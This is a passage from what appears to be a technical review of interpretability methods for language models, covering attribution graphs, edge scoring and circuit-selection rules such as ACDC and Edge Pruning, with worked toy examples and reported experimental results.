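Chen and colleagues also compared UNPACK with ablation, using a score they calculate before passing any credit backwards. For a connection into an attention head, the score measures how much the earlier component's output makes the head's attention scores vary between token positions. For a connection into an MLP block, it is the size of what the earlier component adds to the neurons' inputs. They added up each component's scores over all later heads or all later MLP blocks. Then they subtracted the component's output from the inputs of those heads or blocks and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text.

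In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, removing components with higher scores generally did more damage. The average rank correlation within a layer was 0.72 to 0.86 for connections into attention heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections into MLP blocks.

This is good evidence that the scores identify components that later layers depend on, but weaker evidence about individual edges, because each test cut all of a component's connections of one kind at once. Each correlation is also based on about five components per layer, which the researchers chose to cover the full range of scores, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Some of the agreement may come from components that write large vectors, since these would tend to have both high scores and large effects. These tests also don't cover the backward credit that produced the IOI rankings.

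### Attribution graphs of learned features

The most widely used contribution edges connect features instead of heads. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) find features with a transcoder, a separate network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input while using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to reproduce the activations it receives, which reveals features at one point in the model but not how the MLP block turns one feature into another.

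Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

activation of a feature = JumpReLU(input vector · residual stream)

predicted MLP output = sum over features of (activation × output vector for that layer)

JumpReLU outputs zero when its input is below a threshold and outputs the input unchanged when it is above. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with on the order of a hundred features active at each token position. When they replaced the smaller model's MLP blocks with the largest transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct and had a probability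 below 80%.

Agreement half the time is too little for explaining a particular answer, so they build a corrected copy for each prompt, the local replacement model. They add to each MLP output whatever the transcoder missed, and fix the attention weights and the scale factors in layer normalisation at their values on that prompt. The copy then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. Between one feature and the next it contains only linear operations, so the edge from feature s to feature t has a simple definition:

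edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

wₛₜ = (output vector of s) · J · (input vector of t)

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that describes how a change in the residual stream where s writes would affect the residual stream where t reads, through the residual stream itself and the fixed attention weights. If s writes to several layers before t, the values of wₛₜ for those layers are summed.

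One backward pass from t gives all the edges into it. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to image generators and shows that these edges, plus a constant that collects the biases, add up exactly to the input to t's activation function. In the toy network, with each component as a feature, the edge A→C is 2 × 1 = 2, the edge B→C is 0, and C's constant is −1. A full graph takes many backward passes. Mazur and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 per graph, which took about 40 minutes on one high-end processor.

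The documentation of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, describes the edges as direct effects. This is accurate inside the local replacement model, where setting s to zero while holding all other features fixed would change t's input by exactly the size of the edge. In the original model, the same change can alter attention weights and scale factors, and can affect neurons in ways the transcoder does not reproduce.

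### What the graph leaves out

The corrections that make the copy exact appear in the graph as error nodes. Suppose a transcoder feature stood in for C but had an activation of 0.8 instead of 1. The feature would contribute 2.4 of y's total of 4, B would contribute 1, and the error node would contribute 0.6. An error node has edges to later nodes but none coming in, because the features don't explain how the error arose. The trace stops there, so it leaves out A's part in the 0.6.

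Two scores measure how much of a graph error nodes take up. The completeness score is the share of incoming edge weight that comes from features and token embeddings rather than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is the share of paths from the input to the output that pass only through features. It is the stricter test because a single error node disqualifies a whole path. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement in GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

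Both scores hold the attention weights fixed, so they show what information a head moved between positions but not why it attended to those positions. For example, the 18-layer model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the corresponding letters, but hardly anything from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly affects where the model attends.

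### Influence along every path

Most features reach the output through other features, so a single edge says little about how much a feature matters to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues combine the edges into a score for indirect influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. Let M be the matrix of these fractions. Multiplying M by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, M³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives

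influence = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph has no loops, so no path can be longer than the number of nodes. The right-hand side gives every influence at once without listing any paths.

For the toy network on its clean input, with C's bias counted as a node, the edges into C become 2/3 from A and 1/3 from the bias. The edges into y become 3/4 from C and 1/4 from B:

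| Node | Paths to y | Influence on y |
|---|---|---|
| C | C→y | 3/4 |
| B | B→y | 1/4 |
| A | A→C→y | 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 |
| C's bias | bias→C→y | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 |
| x | x→A→C→y and x→B→y | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 |

The two nodes with no inputs, x and the bias, together account for all of y. But the scores are unsigned, so the table doesn't show that the bias lowers y while B raises it. A feature that adds 5 to a logit along one path and subtracts 5 along another would have a large influence but no net contribution. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which nodes to keep when pruning a graph than for predicting the effect of changing one.

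### Testing the edges by perturbation

The local replacement model gives the same output as the original by construction, so the matching output isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features respond as expected from the edges. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of paths computes the last digit and another computes the approximate size of the sum. The researchers reversed the features for the final 6, which suppressed the features on the last-digit paths and left the others mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same reasoning the expected answer was 92.

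Across the examples, the experimental results mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. The experiments also kept the attention weights fixed, so they could not expose errors that come from ignoring changes in attention.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, ran a much larger test. They wanted graphs of long conversations, which have far too many nodes when every token has its own. Their sparse autoencoder instead learns features from the average activation over one turn, meaning one message from the user or the model. For a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, they estimate that this reduces the number of nodes over four layers from about 128,000 to about 5,000. The edges average over the tokens in the source turn:

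edge = average over tokens of (source activation × slope of the target's input)

To test an edge, they added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target's input. They tested the 40 strongest edges in each graph, for 300 conversations and three kinds of autoencoder, a total of 36,000 interventions. The effect had the predicted sign in at least 95% of cases in every graph. Edge weights correlated substantially with measured effects, though less in longer conversations. The correlations were weaker for turn-averaged features than for features learned from single tokens.

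This test could not have produced a perfect correlation, because an edge weight includes the source feature's activation, while the perturbation had the same length for every feature. If two edges had equal slopes but source activations of 1 and 10, their weights would differ tenfold, but the test would measure the same effect for both. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the test rather than the edges. The near-perfect agreement on signs covers only the strongest edges, so it does not show whether the graphs gave low weights to connections that matter.

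### Features that switch on and off

Small perturbations also avoid errors like the one in the toy network, where C switches off when A falls to zero. The problem is worse for many sparse autoencoders because their features' activations don't fall gradually to zero. A TopK autoencoder gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest positive scores as activations and sets all other activations to zero. A tiny increase in the score of a feature just below the cutoff can therefore make its activation jump from zero to a large value.

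Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested five pairs of public TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off made up 73% to 84% of the total squared change in activations. A standard attribution graph misses most of this change because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention.

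Li's alternative, the margin graph, uses the same slopes but keeps a predicted score for every feature, active or not. It adds the predicted changes to the original scores, then selects the k highest scores again. The margin is how far a feature's score would have to move before the feature switched on or off. In the toy network, the same idea corrects the estimate for A→C. Zeroing A changes C's input from 1 to −1, and applying ReLU again gives C = 0, so y falls by exactly 3.

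Li measured each graph's error as the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change in activations, so predicting no change scores 1. For the main pair of autoencoders, on Pythia-70M, the median error after zeroing a feature was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. Most of the improvement came from selecting features again. When interventions reduced a feature by only 10%, few features switched, and the errors were 0.017 for the standard graph and 0.010 for the margin graph. The standard graph also did well on a pair of ReLU autoencoders, with an error of 0.075, because ReLU features start from zero instead of jumping.

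Li found that the margin graph predicted the features better than the standard graph but predicted the model's output worse. On prompts where the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in logit difference with the real one. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which is lower than the margin graph's.

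Both results can hold because an autoencoder never reproduces the model's activations perfectly:

model's activation = autoencoder's reconstruction + residual

The residual is the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct. When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction can change a lot while the model's activation barely changes, and the residual changes in the opposite direction to make up the difference. Li's test inserted the predicted features but kept the old residual.

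A small example shows the consequence. Suppose the activation has two numbers, each with its own feature, and the autoencoder keeps only the larger one. An intervention moves the activation from (3, 2.9) to (2.9, 3):

| | Predicted features | Old residual | Activation inserted into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard graph | (2.9, 0) | (0, 2.9) | (2.9, 2.9) |
| Margin graph | (0, 3) | (0, 2.9) | (0, 5.9) |
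| True values after the intervention | (0, 3) | – | (2.9, 3) |

The margin graph predicts the features exactly. But the old residual already contains the second number, which the autoencoder had left out, so the inserted activation counts the second number twice and omits the first. The standard graph gets the features wrong and the activation almost right. The mismatch was much milder in the real autoencoders, where the features that switched typically changed the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation changed.

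A researcher who wants to know which features an intervention would switch on should therefore select again. The standard graph may be the better guide to the output, but the evidence for that comes from one task and one pair of autoencoders. Li's graphs also use slopes through everything between the two autoencoders, including the MLP block and changes in attention, so the error figures don't apply directly to the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. The JumpReLU features in those graphs jump at a threshold in much the same way, but Li did not test JumpReLU autoencoders.

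Neither graph is necessary when there are only a few interventions. On the faster of Li's two machines, rerunning the relevant part of the model for the 48 interventions at one position took 2.93 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Li recommends this exact calculation to anyone who only wants to know how the features change.

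## Why use these scores as edge weights, and how do they become a graph?

Patching, gradients and path tracing can each assign a score to every connection in a model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, too many to read as a graph, so researchers use the scores as edge weights and keep the edges with the largest weights. This assumes that connections with larger scores are more worth keeping, which is reasonable but not always true.

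### What an influence score offers as a weight

An influence score has a direction, because patching A's output into C tests whether A affects C, not the reverse. The direction adds little in a transformer, where the architecture already fixes which way every edge points. The sign is more informative because it separates edges that support the right answer from edges that oppose it. Researchers selecting edges usually count a fall in the metric as a positive score, so that supporting edges are positive. The rest of this section follows that convention, which reverses the signs used so far.

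However, a score's sign can depend on the sample of prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same training data. Scores were positive on some samples and negative on others for 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% of the edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

Another advantage is that all the scores are in the metric's units. An edge into a head's query and an edge into an MLP block both get a score in logits, whereas the raw activations of two components have no common scale. The common unit makes it possible to rank all the edges in one experiment, but it doesn't make two experiments comparable. In the toy network, the size of the score for A→C was 3, 1.5 or 6 depending on the replacement value, so an edge can differ between two graphs built with different replacement values,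 even when both graphs are correct.

Adding up all the edge scores usually gives the wrong total effect, even when the scores are in the same units. Corrupting the toy network's input lowers y by 4. The network's five edges, x→A, A→C, C→output, x→B and B→output, have scores of 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1. These add up to 11 because the sum counts the same drop of 3 once for each edge on the path through A and C. Adding only the scores of the edges into the output gives the correct total of 4, but this stops working when components interact, as in the earlier max(p, q) example.

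The best argument for these weights is probably that exact patching scores measure the effect of cutting an edge, and gradient scores estimate it. But both describe cutting one edge while all the others stay intact. Building a circuit cuts thousands of edges at once, so accurate scores for individual edges don't guarantee a good graph. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) criticises EAP for ignoring how an edge's importance depends on which other edges are present.

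### From many measurements to one number per edge

A score starts out as many numbers because it is calculated over many prompts, token positions and activation dimensions. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies EAP to a non-transformer language model, describes the common method of summing these numbers over positions and dimensions, then averaging over prompts.

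Summing over positions gives each edge a single score for the whole prompt. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, the two effects can cancel and the edge may drop out of the graph. A separate node for every position would avoid this but multiply the number of edges. Averaging over prompts can cancel effects in the same way, unless the researcher averages absolute scores.

The researcher must also choose whether to rank edges by signed or absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues note that keeping the edges with the highest signed scores produces circuits that perform better but discards components with strong negative effects, so they use absolute scores.

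The MIB benchmark ranks edges by signed score for its circuit performance ratio (CPR), which rewards circuits that do the task well, and by absolute score for its circuit-model distance (CMD), which rewards circuits that behave like the full model. Because the signed ranking leaves out edges that oppose the answer, a circuit can outperform the model it came from. On IOI in Gemma-2, circuits chosen by greedy selection had a CPR of 5.6, where 1 would mean that they matched the full model on average. A graph built from the signed ranking shows which edges support the right answer, but it is a poor account of how the model reaches its actual output.

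### Four rules for choosing edges

A small invented network shows how much the selection rule matters. Every component is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input:

y = 4 × max(P, Q) + 3F + 2G − N

P and Q both read another component, E. The components E, F, G and N read the input x. The full output is 8 on the clean input, and patching one edge at a time gives these scores:

| Edges | Score of each edge |
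|---|---|
| x→E | 4 |
| E→P, E→Q, P→y, Q→y | 0 |
| x→F, F→y | 3 |
| x→G, G→y | 2 |
| x→N, N→y | −1 |

The edge x→E has the highest score, but every edge after E scores zero, because P and Q can each replace the other.

**Top-n selection** keeps the n edges with the largest absolute scores, wherever they are in the graph. Syed and colleagues select edges this way in EAP. With n = 4, top-n selection keeps x→E, both edges through F, and one of the two edges through G.

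**Greedy selection** starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. With n = 4, it keeps both edges through F and both through G. It never reaches x→E, because the edges out of E score zero.

**A cumulative threshold** keeps edges, strongest first, until they account for a chosen share of the total absolute score. The absolute scores here add up to 16. A 95% threshold requires 15.2, so it keeps all seven edges with nonzero scores. Researchers use such thresholds mainly on attribution graphs, where the thresholds apply to influence along paths instead of patching scores.

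**ACDC** tests edges again as it removes them. Conmy and colleagues define it as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and visit its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, give one incoming edge its corrupted value.
3. If the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the next edge with all earlier removals still in place.

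The invented network has only one output number, so its distance from 8 can stand in for KL divergence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and ACDC tests the edges into y in the order Q, P, F, G, N. Removing Q→y changes nothing, so ACDC drops that edge. With Q→y gone, removing P→y would lower y by 4, so ACDC keeps that edge even though its score was zero. It also keeps the edges from F, G and N, because removing any of them would change y by at least 1. Further back in the network, ACDC removes E→Q, which no longer affects the output, and keeps the other edges.

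Whichever rule they use, researchers usually finish by removing nodes that have no parents or no children left, and they repeat this until none remain. Hanna and colleagues explain that a node without parents receives only corrupted inputs, which is equivalent to leaving it out. A node without children cannot affect the output. This clean-up removes x→E from the selections by top-n and by cumulative threshold, and it also removes the single edge through G from the top-n circuit:

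| Rule | Paths left after clean-up | y with only these edges |
|---|---|---|
| Top-n, n = 4 | F | 3 |
| Greedy, n = 4 | F, G | 5 |
| Cumulative, 95% | F, G, N | 4 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.5 | E through P, F, G, N | 8 |

ACDC keeps nine edges, but the size of its circuit accounts for only part of the difference. With n = 7, top-n and greedy selection would both keep the paths through F, G and N, and y would be 4. With n = 9, either could include a route through E, but only if ties among the zero-scoring edges were broken in favor of that route.

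But ACDC's result depends on the order of the tests. If it tested P before Q, it would keep the route through Q. With a threshold of 1.5, the order would also affect G→y. If ACDC tested G→y before N→y, it would keep G→y, because removing it would lower y from 8 to 6. If it tested N→y just before G→y, it would remove N→y, raising y to 9. It would then remove G→y too, because that would lower y to 7, which is as close to 8 as 9 is. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes the effect of order on ACDC's performance as significant.

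On the task of predicting the end year of a war, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But on IOI, it recovered the negative name movers only when it used KL divergence and very small thresholds. On two transformers compiled from short programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros as replacement values but did poorly with corrupted values.

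The evidence on which rule works best is mixed. Syed and colleagues found that EAP with top-n selection recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy selection produced more faithful circuits than top-n selection from the same kinds of scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia models on copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the larger models, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

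Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute their result to the disconnected edges that top-n selection can leave. The result is therefore evidence against ranking edges independently. It is much weaker evidence against EAP-IG scores themselves, because a greedy search might have connected the same high-scoring edges. The results of Syed and colleagues also concern a different kind of success, finding the edges of a published circuit. A method can find many of those edges and still miss one that the circuit needs to work.

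Every rule also needs a cut-off. The Mamba study sorts the edges and uses binary search to find the smallest set that reaches a target value of the metric. This assumes that adding edges always brings the circuit closer to the target, which is false in the invented network, where greedy selection gives y = 5 with four edges and y = 4 with seven. ACDC's threshold is no easier to choose. When Bayat Makou and colleagues raised or lowered theirs by a factor of about 2.5, the size of the circuit changed by a factor of two to three.

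### Better selection from the same scores

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three changes to the selection.

The simplest method is to require a minimum share of positive edges. If the circuit may have k edges and the minimum share is 0.6, the first 0.6k places go to the edges with the highest positive scores. The rest go to the remaining edges with the largest absolute scores. This prevents an absolute ranking from selecting too many edges that oppose the answer.

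Bootstrapping aims to remove edges whose sign is unreliable. The researchers draw ten datasets from the original one, sampling with replacement, and score every edge on each. They then calculate an interval for each edge:

mean score ± 1.96 × standard deviation ÷ √10

An edge stays only if its whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on one side of zero. The interval is probably too narrow because it uses the standard deviation of the ten scores divided by √10. Each score is already an average over a full resampled dataset, so the standard deviation alone estimates the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Dividing by √10 shrinks that estimate by a factor of about three, so more edges with doubtful scores stay in the graph.

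The last change replaces greedy selection with integer programming, which chooses the edges as a set. It maximises the total score of up to k edges, while requiring every node in the circuit except the input and output to have at least one edge in and one edge out. In the invented network with k = 7, it would keep the path x→E→P→y along with the paths through F and G, for a total score of 14. It includes the zero-scoring edges E→P and P→y because they connect x→E to the output, which greedy selection never does.

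On the test sets, the combinations that Nikankin and colleagues chose for each measure gave these results. Higher is better for CPR and lower is better for CMD:

| Model and task | CPR, greedy | CPR, integer programming + bootstrapping | CMD, greedy | CMD, integer programming + ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.49 | 2.51 | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.27 | 2.51 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
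| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.62 | 5.45 | 0.066 | 0.076 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.06 | 1.09 | 0.185 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.88 | 1.91 | 0.088 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.046 | 0.045 |

Each combination improved four of the six results, mostly by very little, and the researchers had to choose the ratio separately for each model and task. On the validation data, bootstrapping raised CPR in all six cases, but on IOI in Qwen-2.5 it worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. Bootstrapping seems more useful for finding edges that support the answer than for reproducing the model's behaviour.

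Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but the resulting circuits were not significantly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that EAP-IG scores differ from the edges' true importance. Double counting may also contribute, even if the scores are exact, because adding up edge scores counts a path's effect once for each of its edges. For example, if every edge scores 3, one path of four edges has a total score of 12, and so do two separate paths of two edges each. In an additive network, the single path preserves 3 points of the metric, while the two paths preserve 6.

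### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, doesn't score edges one at a time. It gives every edge a mask z between 0 and 1, which blends the clean and corrupted values that the later component reads:

value passed along the edge = z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the circuit's output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes more and more masks towards zero. At the end, the researchers round each mask to 0 or 1. In the invented network, removing both P→y and Q→y would change the output by 4, so the training objective penalizes removing them together, an effect that neither edge's own score shows.

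Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small with 30 sentence templates, removing about 96.6% of the edges each time:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP, top-n | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing randomly between the two names would give a KL divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than guessing. On two easier tasks, including IOI with a single template, ACDC and EAP came much closer to Edge Pruning as long as the circuits kept more edges. The advantage of choosing edges jointly may therefore depend on how varied the prompts are.

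Edge Pruning also works on much larger models such as CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges. On a task about true and false expressions, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. This took 32 high-end processors, partly because every component needs its own version of the residual stream during training.

A trained mask is not an influence score because it doesn't show the size or sign of an edge's effect, so a researcher who wants a weighted graph still has to patch the remaining edges. Optimisation can also find a circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested an older method, subnetwork probing, which learns masks for whole components. According to Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, subnetwork probing recovered published circuits better than ACDC overall, with an average score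 of 0.692 against 0.596, where 0.5 is chance. But unlike ACDC, it also found apparently successful circuits in networks with scrambled weights, which should have been unable to do the task.

### Combining scores with learned masks

Attribution scores can make Edge Pruning faster. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first remove the edges with the lowest EAP scores, then train masks for the rest. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The two methods had almost the same KL divergence (0.188 and 0.190) and logit difference (3.42 and 3.48).

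The hybrid kept all four S-inhibition heads, while EAP alone dropped some of them at the same circuit size. Gu and colleagues set the first cut-off very low so that edges with small individual scores would survive. A low cut-off would not help in the invented network, where the edges through P and Q score exactly zero and might never reach the second stage. The study covers only one model and one task, so it's unclear how often the filter removes edges that matter.

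Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, avoid this risk by using EAP-IG scores as the masks' starting values. Every edge stays available, and training can raise a mask that started low. They also tried averaging the scores of three EAP variants, first alone and then with the refined masks.

Scores from different methods are on different scales, so they have to be converted before they can be combined. Mask values lie between 0 and 1 and have no sign, so Mondorf and colleagues took the sign from either the EAP-IG score or the gradient with respect to the mask. To include Information Flow Routes, whose scores for the edges into each node add up to 1, they had to normalise the other methods' scores to match. They got clearly weaker results with Information Flow Routes and left it out of their final entries.

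On the competition's private test set, averaged over three combinations of model and task, they reported:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three EAP variants | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging similar gradient methods did not improve results overall, probably because the methods make many of the same errors. Adding the refined masks to that average raised CPR from 2.11 to 2.43 for GPT-2 small on IOI and from 0.79 to 1.19 for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice, but left it unchanged for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. None of the combinations clearly improved CMD, so the ensembles were better at finding edges that support the answer but no better at matching the model.

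### Keeping the edges that survive many settings

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, starts from the problem that different thresholds produce different graphs and there is seldom a clear reason to prefer one. The method takes a single attribution graph and prunes it many times. Each setting combines two cumulative thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. Every edge then gets a stability score:

stability = number of settings in which the edge survives ÷ number of settings

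Edges with a stability of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges contingent if they survive at least half of the settings but not all, and treats the rest as noise.

If each looser graph contained all the stricter ones, the edges that survive every setting would be just those in the strictest graph, and the other settings would add nothing. To avoid this, Parekh pairs a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold and vice versa. For example, thresholds of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keep few nodes but many of the edges between them, while 0.9 and 0.95 do the opposite. With nine such settings, the consensus matched one of the individual graphs for only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and for none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

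The consensus circuits had about one fortieth as many edges as all the pruned graphs combined. Parekh reports that they retained 81% of the total absolute edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. However, on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus failed to beat random selections of the same number of edges. This is hard to reconcile with the retention figures, because a random selection should retain only a few per cent of the weight.

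Parekh also patched the activations of the consensus nodes from a prompt with a different answer. Over 20 prompts, this moved the logits towards the other answer by 19.4 on average. Patching the same number of random nodes moved them by 6.8, and patching nodes with similar influence scores moved them by 1.6. This is good evidence that the consensus finds important features, but the experiment didn't test the edges that the method selects. In a smaller analysis with three settings, an edge's stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with an approximate measure of the effect of removing it.

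Pruning again adds only 0.19 seconds to the time needed to build the graph, so the check is easy to run. But every setting prunes the same graph, with the same scores for the same prompt, so an edge with a wrong score can survive every setting.

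## What do graphs built from correlations show?

Correlational scores give a strong edge to two components whose activations vary together. They need only ordinary runs on many inputs, while all the edge weights so far come from changing a model or following its calculations on one input. Neuroscientists have long used correlations in scans to build graphs of the brain.

### Three kinds of correlational score

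**Pearson correlation** compares the sizes of two activations. If uₖ and vₖ are the activations of two components on input k, and ū and v̄ are their averages, then

r(u, v) = Σ (uₖ − ū)(vₖ − v̄) ÷ √(Σ (uₖ − ū)² × Σ (vₖ − v̄)²)

The correlation between two components' activations across a set of inputs is 1 when they rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 when there is no linear trend. The inputs can be separate prompts or successive tokens of one text.

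**Co-occurrence** considers only whether each component is active. This suits features, which are off most of the time. Let m₁₁ be the number of inputs on which both are active, m₀₀ the number on which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers on which only the first or only the second is. The phi coefficient is

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) ÷ √((m₁₁ + m₁₀)(m₀₁ + m₀₀)(m₁₁ + m₀₁)(m₁₀ + m₀₀))

The phi coefficient equals the Pearson correlation after replacing every activation with 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). A simpler score is the conditional frequency, m₁₁ ÷ (m₁₁ + m₁₀), where m₁₁ counts the cases in which both components are active and m₁₀ counts those in which only the first is. It measures how often the second component is active when the first one is.

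**Partial correlation** tries to remove whatever u and v share with a third component, w:

r(u, v given w) = (r(u, v) − r(u, w) × r(v, w)) ÷ √((1 − r(u, w)²)(1 − r(v, w)²))

Suppose the toy network runs on five inputs, x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A is then 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, B is always half of A, and C is 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table compares the correlational scores with the size of each edge patching score on the clean input:

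| Pair | Edge patching | Pearson | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| A and output | 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| B and output | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C and output | 3 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

A and B correlate perfectly, although neither takes the other as input, because x is a common cause of both. Since A = 2B on every input, A and B correlate equally with everything else. The real edge A→C therefore gets the same score as the absent edge B→C, and running the network on more inputs would not distinguish the two. Phi does even worse on the edges into the output, where it gives the strongest edge, from C, the lowest score because it ignores how large the activations are.

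Partial correlation, the usual remedy for common causes, fails here because r(A, B) is 1. The formula for testing A→C while controlling for B uses that value, so the numerator is 0.97 − 1 × 0.97 = 0, the denominator is also 0, and the score is undefined. Regularising, which means adding a penalty on large weights, still gives a number. But every way of dividing the credit between A and B fits the data equally well, so the penalty determines the division.

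In a real network, two components are seldom perfectly correlated, so controlling for a common cause can remove the correlation it produced. This works only if the researcher has measured the common cause and its influence is roughly linear. Controlling for the wrong component can also create a correlation. If u and v vary independently and w = u + v, then r(u, v) is 0, but the partial correlation given w is −1, because when w is fixed, u can rise only if v falls. This is a real risk in transformers because their components routinely take sums as inputs.

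One component can influence another even when their correlation is zero. For example, if u takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and v = u², their Pearson correlation is zero, although u completely determines v.

### Correlation graphs of whole layers

Correlation graphs are still attractive because they need no task, corrupted input or metric. One forward pass over a text gives a score for every pair of components. They can also group components in the same layer, which an influence graph never connects directly.

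In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built such graphs for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The nodes, which they call neurons, are the individual numbers in the residual stream at one layer (768 in GPT-2 small). They made a separate graph for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens by calculating the Pearson correlation between every pair of these numbers across the text's tokens.

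A probe, a small separate network, was then trained to predict from the graph alone how well the model had predicted the text. On new texts, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-2's performance, compared with 39% for the same kind of probe trained on activations. With only the strongest 1% of correlations kept, the graph probe still accounted for more than 60%. Graphs from middle layers worked best. Probes trained on graphs also predicted when an artwork was released or where a place is better than probes trained on activations.

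Zheng and colleagues conclude that the topology (the pattern of connections) holds much richer information than the activations. That may be true, but part of the advantage could come from the amount of data. GPT-2's graph has about 295,000 distinct correlations per text, while a single activation vector has 768 numbers. Correlations across tokens also capture how activity varies through the text, which is lost when activations are averaged over tokens. The probe may just recognise kinds of text that are easy or hard for the model. In that case, the graph would describe the text's effect on the model well without showing which parts of the model influence which.

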